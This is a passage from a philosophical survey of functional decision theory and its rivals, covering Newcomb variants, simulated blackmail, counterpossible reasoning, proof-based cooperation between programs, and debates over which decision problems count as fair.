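Suppose instead that the predictor examines the agent herself and finds a gene that inclines people to take one box. If she can't tell whether she has the gene, her choice is evidence about it, and EDT recommends one box. But if the gene gives her an initial inclination that she notices, the tickle defence applies and EDT recommends both boxes. CDT recommends both boxes in either case. Ahmed speculates that Shafir and Tversky's subjects thought the program had identified their initial inclinations. If so, they were not facing a real Newcomb's problem.

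Under FDT, the right choice depends on how the predictor uses the gene. The agent would have the gene whatever her reasoning concluded, so if he fills the box for everyone who has it, she should treat it like the lesion and take both boxes. But he might instead combine the gene with other facts about her to model how she thinks, and use the model to predict her decision. According to Yudkowsky and Soares, the model could be a set of notes on scratch paper. If it is accurate enough, his prediction depends on the output of her decision function, and she should take one box.

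### When the agent may be the simulation

Neal doubts that any of these methods could be right 99.99% of the time. A person's choice may depend on whether some memory happens to surface, or whether her pencil breaks halfway through a calculation. He thinks the predictor would have to simulate her thoughts and surroundings in detail. Quantum physics rules out a perfect simulation, because nobody can copy a quantum state without disturbing it, but a rougher one might be good enough. Neal assumes that a mind depends only on how its parts function, so the simulated person would be conscious and could not tell that she was simulated.

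An agent who knows all this can't be sure that the prediction is already in the past. If she is the real person, leaving the clear box costs her $1,000. If she is the simulation, her choice will cause the predictor to fill the real opaque box or leave it empty. Let *s* be her credence that she is the simulation, and suppose that she cares about the real person's money either way. Under CDT, the advantage of taking one box is

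*s* × $1,000,000 − (1 − *s*) × $1,000.

One-boxing has the higher expected payoff when *s*, the agent's probability of being the simulation, is more than 1/1,001. Neal sets *s* at 1/2, since there is one simulation and one real person, which makes the expected payoff from one-boxing $499,500 higher. The argument uses only ordinary causation. The agent supposes that her choice affects either the forecast or what the real person takes, but not both, whereas a functional decision theorist lets both vary together.

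If the predictor runs several imperfect simulations, the chooser may do slightly better by randomising. With three simulations and a forecast that follows the majority, Neal finds that she should take one box with a probability of about 0.99983. On average this earns eight cents more than always taking one box. He thinks this result refutes the idea that the real and simulated people are one person who must always make the same choice. That doesn't count against FDT, because a decision function can also output "randomise with this probability".

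The argument for one-boxing depends on the simulated agent caring about the real one. An agent who cares only about herself can reason that if she is simulated, she will cease to exist soon after choosing, so her choice matters to her only if she is real, and she should take both boxes. Neal finds this attitude bizarre and perhaps incoherent, because people change from minute to minute, so anyone who cares about her own future already cares about someone slightly different from her present self.

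Some commenters on MacAskill's essay took such selfishness more seriously. In the Bomb case, a selfish agent who sees the bomb can reason that she should take Right, because Left will burn her if she is real and her choice makes no difference to her if she is simulated. One commenter objected that, before opening her eyes, she would have wanted to bind herself to take Left. Another replied that she had not bound herself, and said they didn't know how to show that her selfish values were wrong.

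The argument also requires that the predictor run a simulation that the agent might be, but some people are easy to predict without one. If the predictor knows that an agent strictly follows CDT and that she is sure she isn't a simulation, he can work out in a few lines that she will take both boxes. A commenter suggested that any sufficiently accurate model of a conscious agent might itself be conscious, but a few lines of argument surely aren't. So CDT still recommends taking both boxes, while FDT recommends taking only one, because the predictor has worked out what her decision function will output. The simulation argument therefore doesn't make CDT agree with FDT about every highly accurate predictor.

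### Simulated blackmail

In mechanical blackmail, the simulation argument allows a causal decision theorist to pay or refuse, depending on what she expects to do. Suppose the blackmailer simulates her reading his letter and starts the program only if the simulated victim pays. She is now reading the letter and cares about what the real victim loses.

If she is sure she is someone who pays, she expects both the simulated victim and the real one to receive letters, so she gives a probability of 1/2 to being the simulation. Refusing would save the real victim $1,000 if she is the simulation, but cost an extra $999,000 if she is real. So she pays, as she expected.

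If she is sure that she is someone who refuses, she expects the real victim never to receive a letter, so she concludes that she is the simulation. Paying would start the program, and the real victim would then refuse and lose $1,000,000. She therefore refuses, as she expected.

Let *p* be the probability with which both the simulated and the real victim pay. The expected result is

*p* × [*p* × (−$1,000) + (1 − *p*) × (−$1,000,000)] = −$1,000,000*p* + $999,000*p*².

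The victim's expected payoff is $0 when *p* is 0 and −$1,000 when *p* is 1, but about −$250,000 when *p* is near 1/2. A small change from either extreme lowers the payoff, so a victim who starts at *p* = 1 has no reason to move away from it. A functional decision theorist compares the two extremes directly and refuses.

A causal decision theorist can also get stuck refusing when she ought to pay. Suppose the blackmailer starts the program by mistake after 10% of simulated refusals. Always refusing then costs $100,000 on average and always paying costs $1,000, so FDT recommends paying. But a causal decision theorist who expects to refuse thinks she is ten times as likely to be the simulation as the real victim. If she is the simulation, paying raises the chance of a real letter from 10% to 100%, which costs the real victim $900,000 on average. If she is real, paying saves $999,000. She refuses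 because she thinks the first case is ten times as likely and the amounts at stake are similar.

### When CDT can reach the best policy

These examples raise the question of whether CDT can always reach the policy that looks best in advance, given suitable beliefs about who and where the agent is. In *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?*, Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024) answer this question for a wide class of problems. They judge policies in advance as an evidential decision theorist would, so they take into account even a forecast made before the agent's birth. They also suggest that an agent should perhaps treat an accurate prediction of her as a copy of herself, even if nobody simulated her.

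In one of their examples, a 75% accurate predictor tosses a coin. If it lands heads, he fills the box or leaves it empty at random. If it lands tails, he simulates the agent and follows her choice. The agent must decide what probability, *s*, to give to being the simulation. Philosophers have debated a similar question about Sleeping Beauty, who wakes once or twice depending on a coin toss. "Halfers" would keep the probability of tails at 1/2 and divide it equally between the simulated and real agents, so *s* is 1/4. "Thirders" would give equal probability to the three positions she might be in, so *s* is 1/3. CDT recommends taking one box on either view.

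The thirders' answer also fits the values of the policies in advance. With *s* at 1/3, one-boxing has an advantage of about $332,667 for an agent in any one position. Multiplying this by the average number of positions, 1.5, gives $499,000 (allowing for rounding), which is the difference between the advance values of one-boxing ($750,000) and two-boxing ($251,000).

The economists Michele Piccione and Ariel Rubinstein had already shown that, in problems with exact copies, a thirder who follows CDT can always accept the best policy. Roughly, if she could gain by departing from a policy in any of her positions, a slightly different policy would have been better in advance, so the original was not the best. But a policy she can accept isn't always the best one. In the blackmail example, she can also accept paying, although refusing is better.

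Cooper and colleagues extend this to agents who are only roughly alike. They describe the link with a *dependence function* F. If the agent cooperates with probability *p*, her counterpart cooperates with probability F(p). In their example, Dorothea plays a prisoner's dilemma against her twin Theodora, who takes a drug that erases her memory and makes the choice twice. The function is

F(p) = 1/6 + 2p² − (4/3)p³.

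Theodora then behaves as if she ran three simulations of Dorothea each time she chose, followed the majority with probability 5/6 and did the opposite with probability 1/6. That makes six simulations and one real Dorothea, so Dorothea assigns probability 6/7 to being simulated.

An exact model of this kind exists only if F is a certain sort of polynomial. Cooper and colleagues prove that if F is merely continuous (has no sudden jumps), a series of simulation models can come ever closer to it, and the best policies in those models approach the best policies in the real problem. If F also has a slope everywhere, they can define the agent's beliefs about her position without simulations. They prove that CDT with these beliefs accepts every policy that is best in advance, though it may also accept worse ones.

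They also show that the approach can fail when F has a jump. For some such problems, no reasonable theory of these beliefs will always make CDT accept the best policy. For example, suppose the predictor fills the box if and only if the agent is at least 50% likely to take only that box. Her best policy is to toss a fair coin, which gets her the million and an even chance of the extra $1,000 in the clear box. But CDT lets her randomise only if both options look equally good. If a simulated choice would decide whether the box is full, *s*, her credence that she is simulated, must be exactly 1/1,001. If the clear box held $2,000 instead, *s* would have to be 1/501. Her credence would have to change with the amount in the clear box, although the predictor's method had not changed.

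The proofs also assume that the choices of the agent's counterparts are independent once their policies are fixed, and Cooper and colleagues show that the proofs need this assumption. Within these limits, a causal decision theorist can accept the best policy, but she needs a further reason to choose it over the other policies that CDT accepts. If nobody has simulated her, she may also wonder why she should give any credence to being part of somebody else's calculation.

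### Sudden jumps in FDT's advice

MacAskill objects that FDT treats statistics and predictions very differently, although there is no sharp line between them. In his example, a physical process, like the lesion, both inclines people to take one box and causes money to appear in it. FDT recommends taking both boxes. In a second version, a person looks at the process, sees that it will make the agent take one box, and puts the money in. MacAskill presumes that FDT now recommends taking one box, because the person has made a prediction. He asks why it should matter so much that the influence passes through a person.

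MacAskill then imagines a series of cases in which the person understands less and less of what they are doing, and another in which the process gradually becomes more like a predictor. At some point in each series, a tiny physical change would have to switch FDT's advice, which he finds very implausible.

Demski replied that every theory based on expected utility has switches like this. If one option is worth 0.999 and another is worth 1, a tiny change can reverse their order. A small change in the probabilities of different causal structures can also switch what CDT recommends. Demski concluded that MacAskill's real complaint has nothing to do with these switches.

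The payoffs in Newcomb's problem show how a switch in advice can be harmless. Let *d* be the amount by which the chance of a full box would be higher if the agent's decision function output "one box" instead of "both boxes". Under FDT, the advantage of one-boxing is

*d* × $1,000,000 − $1,000.

If *d* rises gradually from 0 for the lesion to nearly 1 for the simulation, FDT's advice switches when *d* reaches 0.001. Near that point the two options are almost equally good, so choosing the wrong one makes little difference. The advice would change more abruptly if *d* jumped. A gradual rise seems likely if errors in a model only weaken the dependence, but without a general way to work out *d*, Yudkowsky and Soares can't show that it never jumps.

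A functional decision theorist can also deny that adding a person changes the advice. A person who only checks for a gene and fills the box according to a rule just passes on the gene's influence, so the agent should still take both boxes.

MacAskill could then ask about two equally accurate predictors, one who checks a gene and one who works through the agent's reasoning. Under FDT, she should take both boxes from the first and one from the second, even if she would be just as likely to find a million either way. Neal's version of CDT can give the same answers if the second predictor's work amounts to a conscious simulation. On his account, she may be the person being simulated, in which case her choice will cause the predictor to fill the box.

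## Supposing that a decision function had a different output

An agent following FDT in Newcomb's problem compares what would happen if her decision function output "one box" with what would happen if it output "both boxes". But a function's output on a given input is a mathematical fact, so one of these suppositions is impossible. If her function outputs "one box" here, then its outputting "both boxes" is as impossible as 6288 + 1048 equalling 7337. Philosophers call a conditional with an impossible "if" part a *counterpossible*.

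On the most widely used account of conditionals, "if A were true, B would be true" means that B is true in the possible situations most like ours in which A is true. If A is impossible, there are no such situations, and the conditional counts as true whatever B is. So if F cannot output "both boxes", the conditional "if F output 'both boxes', the opaque box would be empty" is true, but so is "if F output 'both boxes', the opaque box would be full". The agent needs an account on which the first is true and the second is false.

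Soares and Fallenstein point out that the difficulty affects any deterministic program that evaluates its own options. The program will take only one of them, so to evaluate the others it has to model a world in which it does something that it doesn't actually do, even though it is deterministic. Yudkowsky and Soares call the lack of a satisfactory account of counterpossibles the main drawback of FDT relative to CDT. Soares and Levinstein also accept that FDT needs such an account. For now, they assume that if one copy of a function had a different output, every other copy would too, and they think it is clear what depends on what in the cases they discuss.

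Yudkowsky and Soares regard the problem as technical, not philosophical. They say that mathematicians reason comfortably about claims such as "the twin prime conjecture is false", although either this claim or its negation is probably a contradiction. The comparison is limited, because an unsettled conjecture may be false for all mathematicians know. A functional decision theorist can work out that her function outputs "one box". If she then supposes that it has a different output, she is supposing something she knows to be false.

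Yudkowsky and Soares would like an operation that takes any mathematical statement and returns the probabilities an agent should have on the supposition that it is true. They don't know how to define one, so FDT's formula requires the agent to start with a graph of what depends on her decision function's output. The formula doesn't specify how to construct this graph.

### Imagining a different function

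The agent could instead ask what would happen if she made her decisions with a function other than *d*, the one she actually uses. Yudkowsky and Soares consider this variant and call it FDT′. The agent works out how much she would get with each function on a list of alternatives, then does what the best one would do. It is possible for her to have a different function.

They argue that this fails in Newcomb's problem because the predictor modelled *d*. If the agent imagines only that she is running some other function *f*, his forecast is still of *d*. The chance of a full box is the same whichever *f* she imagines, so she takes both boxes, as under CDT. For one-boxing to be the better choice, she has to imagine that everyone who modelled *d* predicted as if *d* behaved like *f*. But *d* does not behave like *f*, so she is again supposing that a function has an output it could not have.

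This argument assumes that she changes functions after the predictor has studied her. If she had been running *f* all along, he would have studied someone who runs *f* and would probably have predicted what *f* does. Schwarz asks why Yudkowsky and Soares do not use a supposition like this. The agent could suppose that she is the kind of agent who chooses a given option in this problem, which is possible because some agents do choose it. Yudkowsky and Soares seem to assume that a follower of FDT is certain that she follows it, and stays certain whatever else she supposes. Schwarz found no reason for this assumption in their paper.

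### Schwarz's objections

Schwarz's best-known technical objection is that anything follows from a mathematical falsehood. If 1 stands for "one box" and 2 for "both boxes", then supposing that a function which outputs 1 had output 2 implies that 1 = 2. Subtracting 1 from both sides gives 0 = 1, and multiplying by a million gives $0 = $1,000,000. Mathematicians accept such consequences when they prove something by contradiction. If a functional decision theorist reasons in the same way, she must accept that if FDT recommended two-boxing, the opaque box would be empty, would contain a million dollars, and would contain a round square. She needs a rule that lets her infer a different prediction but not an absurdity.

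The supposition may also break the rules of probability. When the agent supposes that her function outputs 2, she gives that output a probability of 1. She presumably remains certain of the basic axioms of arithmetic, since she could hardly calculate anything without them. But the axioms entail that the output is 1, and anything that follows from a certainty must also have a probability of 1. She therefore gives a probability of 1 to two incompatible outputs, although their probabilities cannot add up to more than 1.

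It is also unclear what she should hold fixed. Say her function outputs "one box" both when the clear box holds $1,000 and when it holds $1,001. The same reasoning produces both outputs, which suggests that if she supposes a different output in the first problem, she should suppose a different one in the second too. But then, Schwarz warns, FDT will sometimes recommend an act because of the advantages of choosing a different act in a different problem. Philosophers understand suppositions about a particular event at a particular time fairly well, but FDT's supposition is about every occasion on which anyone runs the function.

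Schwarz also disagrees with Yudkowsky and Soares about a *representation theorem*. A theorem of this kind shows that if an agent's preferences obey certain axioms, she chooses as if she were maximising expected utility. Joyce proved one in 1999 that covers both EDT and CDT, because it leaves open how an agent should work out what would happen if she acted. Yudkowsky and Soares say that it covers FDT too, since FDT differs from CDT only on that point.

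Schwarz doubts that Joyce's theorem applies to FDT. The theorem assumes that an agent's probabilities remain coherent when she supposes something, and an impossible supposition may make them incoherent. It also assumes that she evaluates an act by supposing a situation in which she performs it. FDT violates this assumption in the blackmail cases, where a victim who supposes that her decision function outputs "refuse" mostly imagines situations in which she receives no demand. A new theorem about preferences between outputs or policies might avoid this problem, because an agent can have a policy of refusing even if nobody ever threatens her, but Yudkowsky and Soares do not supply one.

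They also accuse causal decision theorists of imagining something impossible, namely that the agent's act changes while her decision function stays the same. Schwarz denies this. When he asks what would happen if she took one box, he imagines that her decision function outputs "one box" and that the predictor has made a mistake. That situation is possible unless the predictor is infallible.

### Kocurek's two readings

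Kocurek argued in 2024 that most agents don't need counterpossibles to follow FDT. The argument depends on an ambiguity in the phrase "my decision function". The phrase "the number of planets" has a similar ambiguity. There are eight planets, but if someone says "if the number of planets were nine", we can suppose that there is one more planet without supposing that 8 equals 9.

On the *de dicto* reading, "my decision function" likewise means whichever function the agent turns out to have. She could have had a different function, so her decision function, read this way, could have output "both boxes". On the *de re* reading, the phrase refers to the function she actually has, in every situation she imagines. Only the *de re* reading produces a counterpossible, and Yudkowsky, Soares and Levinstein use that reading.

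Kocurek thinks that the *de re* reading is irrelevant to most people, because they can't observe how they make decisions and don't know which function they are running. Their calculations of expected utility should reflect this uncertainty, and they do on the *de dicto* reading, which allows for all the functions that a person might be running.

The problem returns for an agent who satisfies a condition that Kocurek calls Counterfactual Robustness. Let D be whichever function the agent has, and let δ be the particular one she actually has. Write P(X ‖ Y) for the probability of X on the supposition that Y were true. The condition is that, for an option *a*,

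P(D = δ ‖ D outputs *a*) = P(D = δ ‖ δ outputs *a*) = 1.

Whichever output she supposes, she remains certain that she would be running δ. With a few modest further assumptions, the two readings then give the same results. Supposing that her function, whichever it is, outputs "both boxes" now amounts to supposing that δ outputs "both boxes", which is impossible if δ outputs "one box".

Kocurek gives examples of people who might satisfy the condition. Someone might use years of therapy or a series of brain scans to learn which function she runs. A decision theorist might be so convinced by the arguments for a theory that she is certain she would follow it whatever it recommended. The condition may suit artificial agents better, since they may have access to their own source code, and the original purpose of FDT was to guide such agents.

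But Counterfactual Robustness requires an AI system to be certain that it would have had the same program even if its choice had been different, and knowing its source code is not enough to establish that. A system that has read its own program can still suppose that its makers had given it a different one, just as a woman who is certain that her eyes are brown can suppose that they were blue. So Kocurek's answer may cover more artificial agents than Kocurek allows.

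### Making the probabilities coherent

For agents who do satisfy the condition, Kocurek offers a way to keep the probabilities coherent. The worst case is an agent who supposes a plain contradiction, "A and not A". If the contradiction has probability 1, then A and "not A" both have probability 1. But by the rules of probability, if A has probability 1, "not A" should have probability 0.

Kocurek thinks that this argument confuses what "not" means in the agent's own reasoning with what it means to the theorist who describes her. Intuitionist logicians, for example, do not accept that every statement of the form "A or not A" is true, so they may give such a statement a probability below 1 when "not" has their meaning. The theorist can still say that their probabilities for A and for not-A add up to 1 when "not" has its classical meaning.

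The rules of probability apply to "not" in the theorist's sense. An agent who supposes a contradiction gives "A and not A" a probability of 1 in her own sense, but the sentence has a probability of 0 in the theorist's sense, so her probabilities are coherent. This removes one of Schwarz's two doubts about Joyce's theorem, but it doesn't resolve the case of the victim who refuses a demand that never arrives.

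Kocurek treats counterpossible reasoning in general as a change in how one interprets words. For example, "if 1 were a prime number, 6 would have more than one prime factorisation" is true if we let "prime" cover 1 as well, since 6 is then both 2 × 3 and 1 × 2 × 3, and no number has to change its properties. To evaluate a counterpossible, an agent considers reasonable reinterpretations that make the "if" part true and checks whether they also make the rest true.

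It is hard to say which reinterpretations are reasonable. Kocurek says that this depends on the context and that the problem of counterpossibles therefore lingers. In Newcomb's problem, the agent could reinterpret her terms so that her function and the predictor's model of her both output "both boxes", or so that only her own output changes. The first reinterpretation would lead her to take one box and the second to take both, so the method doesn't help her choose between FDT and CDT. Kocurek also suggests that artificial agents might learn by trial which ways of reasoning about counterpossibles earn the most utility in typical situations. That might work in practice, but it would not explain why those ways of reasoning are correct.

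### Whether the ordinary reading is enough

According to Kocurek, the *de dicto* reading still gives the verdicts FDT's supporters want in three standard cases. In Newcomb's problem, the agent takes one box, because a predictor who studied someone with a two-boxing function would probably have left the opaque box empty. In Death in Damascus, she stays in Damascus, because Death would have foreseen her choice whatever function she had. In the smoking lesion case, she smokes, because having a different function would not have removed her lesion.

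Kocurek doesn't test the reading on the twin prisoner's dilemma, which is a harder case. If the agent had had a function that outputs "defect", perhaps her twin would have had it too, if we imagine a change in some design from which both were made. But if we imagine a change only in her, her twin still cooperates, so she defects and gets $1,001,000 instead of $1,000,000. The version of CDT that MacDermott and colleagues describe, in which an agent sets her decision rule instead of her act, gives the same pair of verdicts.

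If the other player is an alien whose species developed the same theory of choice independently, the two players have no shared design to change. Under FDT as Yudkowsky and Soares state it, the agent still cooperates, because she supposes a different output wherever anyone runs the function. On the ordinary reading, she has no reason to think that the alien would have reasoned differently if she had.

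Forecasts made before the agent's birth cause a similar problem. She has to say from what time she would have had the different function, and she has the same difficulty picking that date as Fisher has with his critical point.

On the ordinary reading, FDT is hard to distinguish from Fisher's theory or Gauthier's. But Schwarz gives an example that separates FDT, as Yudkowsky and Soares state it, from any theory about the agent's own dispositions. A man is deciding whether to have children. He knows they would make him miserable, but he would rather exist miserably than not exist, and he believes that his father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If he supposes that FDT recommends having no children, then his father would probably have had none, and he would not exist. So FDT recommends having children. But if he supposes only that he himself is disposed to have none, his father's choice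 need not change, and he can stay childless.

Schwarz presents this as a strange result. But an agent who cooperates with the alien relies on the same kind of reasoning, so a functional decision theorist can't easily give it up.

She might keep the ordinary reading and treat "my function outputs 'defect'" as evidence, instead of asking what would happen if it were true. She would then cooperate with the twin and with the alien. But if a lesion influences which function people have, she would also treat "my function outputs 'smoke'" as evidence that she has the lesion, so she would refrain from smoking. The impossible supposition is attractive because it lets her cooperate with every twin and still ignore the lesion.

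### Programs that prove things about each other

In some settings, mathematicians can prove that two programs' choices are linked without supposing that either program had a different output. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) studies games between programs that can read each other's source code. Earlier writers had described a program, now known as CliqueBot, that cooperates if the other program's code is identical to its own and defects otherwise, even against an equivalent program written in another language.

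FairBot is more flexible and cooperates if it can prove that the other program will cooperate with it, and otherwise defects. It looks for proofs in Peano arithmetic, a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers. As long as everything provable from these axioms is true, FairBot never cooperates with a program that defects against it.

Two FairBots cooperate when they meet, even though each seems to need a proof about the other before it can cooperate. The reason is a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. Suppose the axioms prove that *if* a statement S is provable, then S is true. By Löb's theorem, the axioms then prove S itself. Let S be "both FairBots cooperate". If S is provable, each FairBot will find a proof that the other cooperates, so each will cooperate and S will be true. The axioms prove this conditional because it follows from the programs' code. By Löb's theorem,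 they therefore prove S, and both programs find the proofs they need.

FairBot also cooperates with programs that always cooperate, when it could gain by defecting. Barasz and colleagues therefore designed PrudentBot, which also requires a proof that the other program would defect against a program that always defects. For this second proof, PrudentBot may assume that Peano arithmetic is consistent. Without that assumption, it couldn't prove that FairBot finds no proof that the constant defector cooperates.

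| | Exact copy of itself | Equivalent program, written differently | Program that always cooperates |
|---|---|---|---|
| CliqueBot | Cooperates | Defects | Defects |
| FairBot | Cooperates | Cooperates | Cooperates |
| PrudentBot | Cooperates | Cooperates | Defects |

PrudentBot's choices match FDT's advice, which is to cooperate with a twin and defect against someone whose cooperation doesn't depend on one's own reasoning.

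A real program can't search through infinitely many proofs. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (Critch, 2016) considers a FairBot that searches only for proofs up to some maximum length. Two such programs cooperate if the limit is large enough and defect if it is too small. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) formalizes results of this kind in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof. How large the limit has to be is one of the open problems for mathematicians in *Math for AI Safety* (Levine, 2026).

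These results don't show that FDT is correct. A person who chooses which program to enter causally affects what the other program reads. A causal decision theorist can therefore enter FairBot, for the same reason that she would take a pill to make herself a one-boxer. FairBot also has no options to compare, since its author has already decided when it will cooperate.

A program that does compare its own options by searching for proofs can run into Schwarz's first objection. In *Embedded Agency*, Demski and Garrabrant (2019) discuss a program that can take either $5 or $10. It looks for a proof of what it would get by taking each, then takes whichever gets it more according to the proof. Suppose there were a proof that it gets $5 if it takes the $5 and nothing if it takes the $10. On finding this proof, the program would take the $5. "If it takes the $10, it gets nothing" would then be true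 because the "if" part is false. So the whole statement is true if it is provable, and by Löb's theorem it is therefore provable. If the program finds this proof first, it takes the $5.

Demski and Garrabrant call this a *spurious proof*. Looking for the shortest proofs first does not reliably avoid it, because spurious proofs can be short. Making the program unsure of its situation doesn't guarantee sensible answers either. They conclude that such a program still needs a way to reason about logically impossible options.

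Proof-based cooperation also assumes that each program can read the other's code and that the axioms prove only truths. Duclaux and colleagues call full access to the code a strong assumption, since agents usually know much less about each other. Levine suggests that an agent facing an unfamiliar program may need degrees of confidence about what that program will do before any proof is available. An agent using *logical induction* assigns probabilities to mathematical statements, much as a market sets prices, and revises them as it proves more theorems.

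Some functional decision theorists hope to replace the supposition with an ordinary conditional probability, by conditioning on a statement about what the agent's decision function outputs. But Yudkowsky and Soares say they have no definition of such probabilities that works when the statement is false.

### Stating how policies may be related

The 2025 paper *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* proposes another way to avoid counterpossibles. Its agents are uncertain which universe they live in, and each possible universe includes the agent and its policy. When an agent considers an act, it rules out the universes in which it does something else and predicts what will happen in those that remain. If similar agents tend to have similar policies, its own act is evidence about what they will do. The agent doesn't have to suppose that a function has an impossible output, because it doesn't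 know which policy it has.

This doesn't yet settle what an agent should expect from an act that it is certain not to perform. The paper settles this with an explicit statement of which universes are allowed and how likely each one is, called the *dependency distribution*, *q*. If an act has some chance of happening under the agent's actual policy, the agent uses the true probabilities of what would follow; otherwise, it uses *q*. A set of policies is an *embedded equilibrium* if no agent expects to do better, by these probabilities, with a different policy.

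Suppose that two twins always cooperate. If *q* allows only universes in which their choices match, a twin that considers defecting expects the other to defect too. With the payoffs used earlier, it would get $1,000 instead of $1,000,000, so mutual cooperation is an equilibrium. But if *q* treats the other twin's policy as independent, the twin expects the other to go on cooperating. Defecting would then get it $1,001,000, so mutual cooperation is not an equilibrium. While both cooperate, neither can observe anything that shows which *q* is right. According to the paper, *q* must come from outside, for instance from facts about genetic kinship or from a designer who makes copies of an agent play each other.

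The agents can sometimes learn that they are alike. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, let α be the probability that each agent initially gives to the two having the same policy. Let *m* be the probability that a policy drawn from the agent's prior beliefs always defects against a constant defector. The agents eventually start to cooperate, and never stop, if

α > m/(1 + m).

Otherwise they always defect. If *m* is 0.25, for example, α must be above 0.2 for them to cooperate. At first both agents defect, and each matching move makes it more likely that they have the same policy, until cooperating looks better. So what they learn depends on the beliefs they start with. An agent may also start convinced that departing from its policy in any way would be a sign that it lives in a bad universe. It would then never depart from the policy, and so never find out whether this belief was wrong.

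The paper says that its agents capture some of FDT's core intuitions, and it describes the approach as a form of EDT because the agents condition on their acts. Such an agent would presumably give EDT's answers in other cases too, paying the termite predictor and taking both boxes when it could see that both were full.

The paper's strongest results are about idealised agents that no computer could run. These agents can predict each other consistently only if they all consult the same oracle, an imaginary device whose answers already take every agent's reasoning into account.

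## Do functional decision theorists fare better?

FDT lacks an account of how to suppose that a function had a different output, but Yudkowsky and Soares recommend it mainly because they think its followers end up with more utility than followers of CDT or EDT across a wide range of problems. Whether this is true depends on how we measure success.

### Two ways to keep score

Suppose that 1,000 causal decision theorists and 1,000 functional decision theorists face Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes, and that the predictor is right about 99% of each group.

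| | See a full box | See an empty box | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| CDT | 10 people get $1,001,000 each | 990 people get $1,000 each | $11,000 |
| FDT | 990 people get $1,000,000 each | 10 people get $1,000 each | $990,010 |

The functional decision theorists do no better within either column, but they get $979,010 more on average, because nearly all of them see a full box. This is an example of Simpson's paradox.

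The contrast is sharper in mechanical blackmail. Suppose the blackmailer threatens everyone who would pay and, by mistake, 0.09% of those who would refuse. Out of 10,000 functional decision theorists, nine receive a letter, refuse to pay and lose $1,000,000 each. All 10,000 causal decision theorists receive a letter and pay $1,000 each. Anyone who receives a letter loses far less by paying, but the functional decision theorists lose $9 million in total, while the causal decision theorists lose $10 million.

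Schwarz distinguishes two measures of how well agents do. The first compares how they do once they face a given choice. The second also counts which choices they come to face, and it is the right one for an engineer who wants to build an agent that gets the most utility over its lifetime. Schwarz accepts that purely selfish agents in a world like ours might do better over their lifetimes if they followed FDT. But he thinks it is better to test a decision theory by how its followers do across a wide range of problems, however they came to face them. By that test, selfish causal decision theorists generally do better. He admits that he can't prove his test is better.

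One of his readers objected that CDT's victories are impossible, since a perfect predictor never shows a full box to someone who would take both. Schwarz answered that he had fallible predictors in mind. The reader also pointed out, correctly, that CDT's victories are then rare, but how often a situation arises matters only on the second measure.

### Does Newcomb's problem reward irrationality?

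Causal decision theorists have long said that one-boxers are richer because Newcomb's problem rewards irrationality. Someone can always invent a problem that rewards a bad theory. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine "alphabetical decision theory", which tells an agent to choose whichever option comes first in the alphabet. It usually gives terrible advice, and if a predictor paid a million dollars to everyone who followed it, nobody would conclude that it is the correct theory of rational choice.

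Yudkowsky and Soares first reply that people already know from other problems that alphabetical decision theory is bad, so they have a reason to dismiss its one success. People have no such independent evidence against FDT, and calling one-boxing irrational assumes the point in dispute. The second reply is that the alphabetical predictor pays people for how they decide, whereas Newcomb's predictor pays them for what he expects them to choose, so anyone who predictably takes one box can collect the million, whatever their reasons.

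In *Success-First Decision Theories*, Greene (2018) agrees with the second reply. A predictor who rewarded irrationality as such would create a very different problem. Greene thinks that two-boxers should accept that rational people end up poorer in Newcomb's problem, without softening this by blaming the predictor. This position is consistent, but two-boxers who adopt it must give up the suggestion that the game is rigged.

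### Which problems are fair?

Yudkowsky and Soares claim only that FDT seems to match or beat its rivals in every *fair problem*, where the agent has accurate beliefs and the outcome depends only on how she behaves in that problem. They don't claim that it does best everywhere, since a mind reader could pay people for following EDT or punish them for following FDT, and could do the same with any other theory. Greene makes a similar distinction with a medical example. A flu treatment may be effective even if patients on a placebo do better because somebody poisoned everyone who took the real drug.

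It is hard to make this idea of fairness exact, as Yudkowsky and Soares themselves show. Suppose someone keeps a copy of a functional decision theorist and punishes anybody who makes the same choice as the copy. The rule seems to concern only what people do, but the functional decision theorist always matches her own copy and so always loses, while a causal decision theorist may escape. Yudkowsky and Soares think that this is unfair to her, and that we should compare her result with the causal decision theorist's result against a copy of himself. They don't know how to find the matching problem in general, and they have no formal test of fairness or formal definition of an optimal decision theory. Their evidence is that they have tried and failed to construct an intuitively fair problem where FDT loses to a rival.

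Schwarz objects that even the informal definition of a fair problem favours FDT, because the theories disagree about what an outcome "depends" on. If evidence is enough for dependence, EDT will often do better than FDT. A causal decision theorist will say that Newcomb's problem isn't fair, because the payoff depends partly on what is already in the opaque box, which the agent can't control. FDT therefore does best only if its supporters decide which problems count as fair.

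Greene's version of the condition avoids this difficulty, since it requires only that the rule for paying people not refer to the theory they follow. Newcomb's problem meets this condition. But the game with the copy seems to meet it too, because its rule refers only to choices. FDT loses that game. Greene suspects that no theory does best in every problem that meets reasonable conditions.

### Newcomb's Revenge

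In a case that Schwarz calls Newcomb's Revenge, the agent again finds $1,000 in a clear box beside an opaque one. This time a demon has worked out what she would do in the original Newcomb's problem, and has put $1,000,000 in the opaque box only if she would take both boxes there. Everyone should take both boxes in Newcomb's Revenge, since the demon ignores what people do in it. People who would take one box in the original problem therefore get $1,000, and people who would take both get $1,001,000.

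By Yudkowsky and Soares's definition, this problem is unfair, because the payoff depends on how the agent would behave in a different problem. They mention a mind reader who pays people for being two-boxers and set such cases aside. Schwarz sees no relevant difference between Newcomb's problem and the demon's, since the predictor gives a million dollars to people he believes to be one-boxers and the demon gives it to people she believes to be two-boxers.

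The one difference is that the agent in Newcomb's problem is now making the choice that the predictor forecast, while the agent in Newcomb's Revenge isn't. This may matter to what she should do, but it doesn't matter to someone deciding which disposition to acquire or build into a machine. That person needs to know how common each case is. If both are equally common and every prediction is correct, one-boxers average $500,500 and two-boxers $501,000. One-boxers do better as long as fewer than about 49.97% of the cases are Newcomb's Revenge.

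One of Schwarz's readers argued that such demons are much rarer than Newcomb's predictors. People often decide whether to trust someone by judging her character, and they reward those who will not take advantage of them, but hardly anyone rewards people for being untrustworthy. Schwarz replied that these everyday cases may not be much like Newcomb's problem, because real people also care about their integrity and reputation.

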